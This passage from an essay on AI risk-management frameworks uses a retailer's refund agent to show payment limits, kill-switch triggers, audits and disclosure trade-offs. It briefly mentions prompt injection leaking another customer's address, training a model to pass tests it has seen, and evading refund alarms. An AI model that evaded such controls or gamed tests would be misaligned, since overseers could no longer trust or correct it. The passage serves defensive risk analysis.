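| Stalls | No customer waits over 15 minutes for a person or a scheduled call | A monthly count | The queue log and California's law |
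| Owed refunds not paid | Ten a month (J) | None yet | The next audit will count them |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The current model, instructions and four tools, for product lines that the retailer has tested (J); other requests go to staff |
| Controls | Payments above $200 (J) wait for a person; the payment tool rejects unknown cards and repeat refunds; the look-up tool returns only the writer's account; a filter checks replies |
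| Triggers | The 30th payment in an hour (J) or a duplicate payment switches off the payment tool; another customer's address in a reply stops all replies |
| Re-testing | Staff replay 1,000 past requests (J) with a simulated payment tool after any change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Records | Every wrong payment, leak, stall and near-miss, with its cost, cause and repair, plus the number of requests each model version handled |
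| Decision-makers | Anyone on duty may stop the agent; the refund manager restarts payments and the head of operations restarts replies |
| Outside check | An auditor from outside the refund team draws the random sample and sees the logs and labels |

The estimated cost of wrong refunds is within the tolerance, but its upper limit is not. Two errors in 1,000 requests suggest 20 a month, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 63. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance whether the estimate or the upper limit must stay below $2,000. If it chose the upper limit and audited 6,000 requests, finding 12 errors would put that limit at about $1,940. Auditing 1,000 requests a month, it would need half a year, and the developer might replace the model before then.

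Using the upper limit gives the retailer a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to include one in case their tests are wrong or their safeguards fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often leave one out.

The estimate for leaks is much weaker. The single-account look-up tool removes one of the two causes in the earlier fault tree, a hidden instruction that makes the agent fetch someone else's address. The other cause, a fault in the tool, occurs once in 60,000 requests, and the filter misses one wrong address in 20. Together, these rates give one leak in 1.2 million requests, or one every ten years.

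The retailer can test the filter by planting 59 wrong addresses. If the filter catches them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%. The figure of one in 60,000 is still a guess, and waiting for data would take too long, because a full year without a leak would only rule out rates above about three a year.

The page should list the estimate for unpaid refunds as missing until the retailer has one, so an executive can see that nobody has measured this loss to customers.

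### Gaps in science and gaps in practice

Some of the entries marked J need research, and others need only more work. Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI and label all but one by type. Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 12 are failures to apply practices that experts already accept, and 18 are areas where frontier AI fits poorly with established risk management.

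The failures to apply known practice include leaving foreseeable misuse out of a system's scope, applying risk criteria inconsistently and reporting incidents without linking them to repairs. Developers also often lack clear rules for using new models inside the company. A framework can already require developers to fix these problems. The retailer, for example, needs no new research to name who may restart the agent or to record how many requests each model version handles.

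The scientific gaps include how to judge whether controls work, how to infer real-world harm from capability tests and how to build sufficiently complete risk models. Machine unlearning, for example, aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but its effectiveness is hard to judge because attackers can often bring that knowledge back. The retailer's controls are simpler, and it can test the $200 limit in an afternoon by asking a copy of the agent to pay $201.

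Where older methods don't fit frontier AI well, a framework can require an organisation to answer a question but can't supply a settled method for answering it. For example, it can require the organisation to state whether one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a whole system.

### One framework or one for each sector

The best argument for a single framework is that companies use the same model for many purposes. A retail chain might use one rented model for refunds, credit checks and questions about medicines. Under three sector frameworks, the chain would examine the model three times and might still miss a fault that affected all three uses. Sector rules also give companies a reason to claim that a system belongs to the category with the lightest duties, a risk that Ziosi and colleagues raise for any scheme that classifies AI systems. Irigoyen and colleagues contrast the EU's general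 law with the decentralised American approach, which promotes innovation but risks uneven enforcement.

Supporters of sector frameworks can reply that only specialists know which failures matter and how to count them. Luxardo and colleagues want guidance tailored to specific devices, and point out that a joint implant in an adult carries very different risks from an automatic insulin system used by a child. A sector can also agree on a limit, as in US aviation, where the regulator rather than each company sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

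The history of ISO 14971 is a reason to use the same ten contents in every sector but let each sector choose its units and set minimum tolerances. Without those minimums, companies with similar products could continue to accept very different risks, as medical device makers can.

### Numbers or qualitative judgement

People can compare numbers, add them up and check them against later results. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Two managers may both call leaks "unlikely" when one means once in five years and the other means once in 50 years.

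The case for judgement is strongest where data are missing or a harm has no natural unit. *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* notes that manufacturers often can't practically give a numerical likelihood, and it offers descriptive levels instead. Ziosi and colleagues add that harms such as discrimination are difficult to estimate clearly. Pricing them anyway could produce a figure that nobody believes but that the company still uses to decide how it spends its money.

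But descriptive levels can still lead to false precision. The guide for device makers assigns each level a rank and multiplies the ranks. The retailer's scores were also products of ranks, and they put its smallest expected loss above its largest.

A framework could require a number, with a range, wherever an organisation can count cases, and require it to label guesses as guesses. The organisation can describe other harms in words, provided that the description leads to an action. For example, if the agent hands over requests written in imperfect English far more often than other requests, the retailer should investigate even though nobody has put a price on the harm.

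### Full publication or withheld detail

Publishing the evidence and method behind an assessment protects against assessors who depend on the company they assess. According to research that Ziosi and colleagues cite, the developer often chooses and pays the "external" auditor, defines the scope and may be able to veto negative results. Outsiders who could see the evidence could find mistakes that such an auditor missed or could not report. They could also reuse the method, which is the main purpose of a general framework.

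But some details help attackers. A thief who knew the retailer's limits could stay under them by filing only a few $190 claims an hour. A developer has more to protect, since its test results may explain how to misuse a model. Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass the tests. Ziosi and colleagues find that ways to protect both sides remain largely unexplored.

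The retailer can compromise fairly easily. It can publish its losses, tolerances, methods, sample sizes and results, and show its payment limits and triggers only to an auditor whose report it can't veto. Customers would know that the estimate for wrong refunds is based on two errors in 1,000 requests, but not how to avoid the alarms.

The same compromise is harder for developers of frontier models, because the evidence they withhold may determine whether the risk is acceptable. Proposals for giving assessors access range from sampling a model's outputs to examining its parameters in a secure environment, and experts have not agreed how much access is enough. In the meantime, a developer can publish a list of what it withheld and let the assessor state whether the missing material would change the conclusion.
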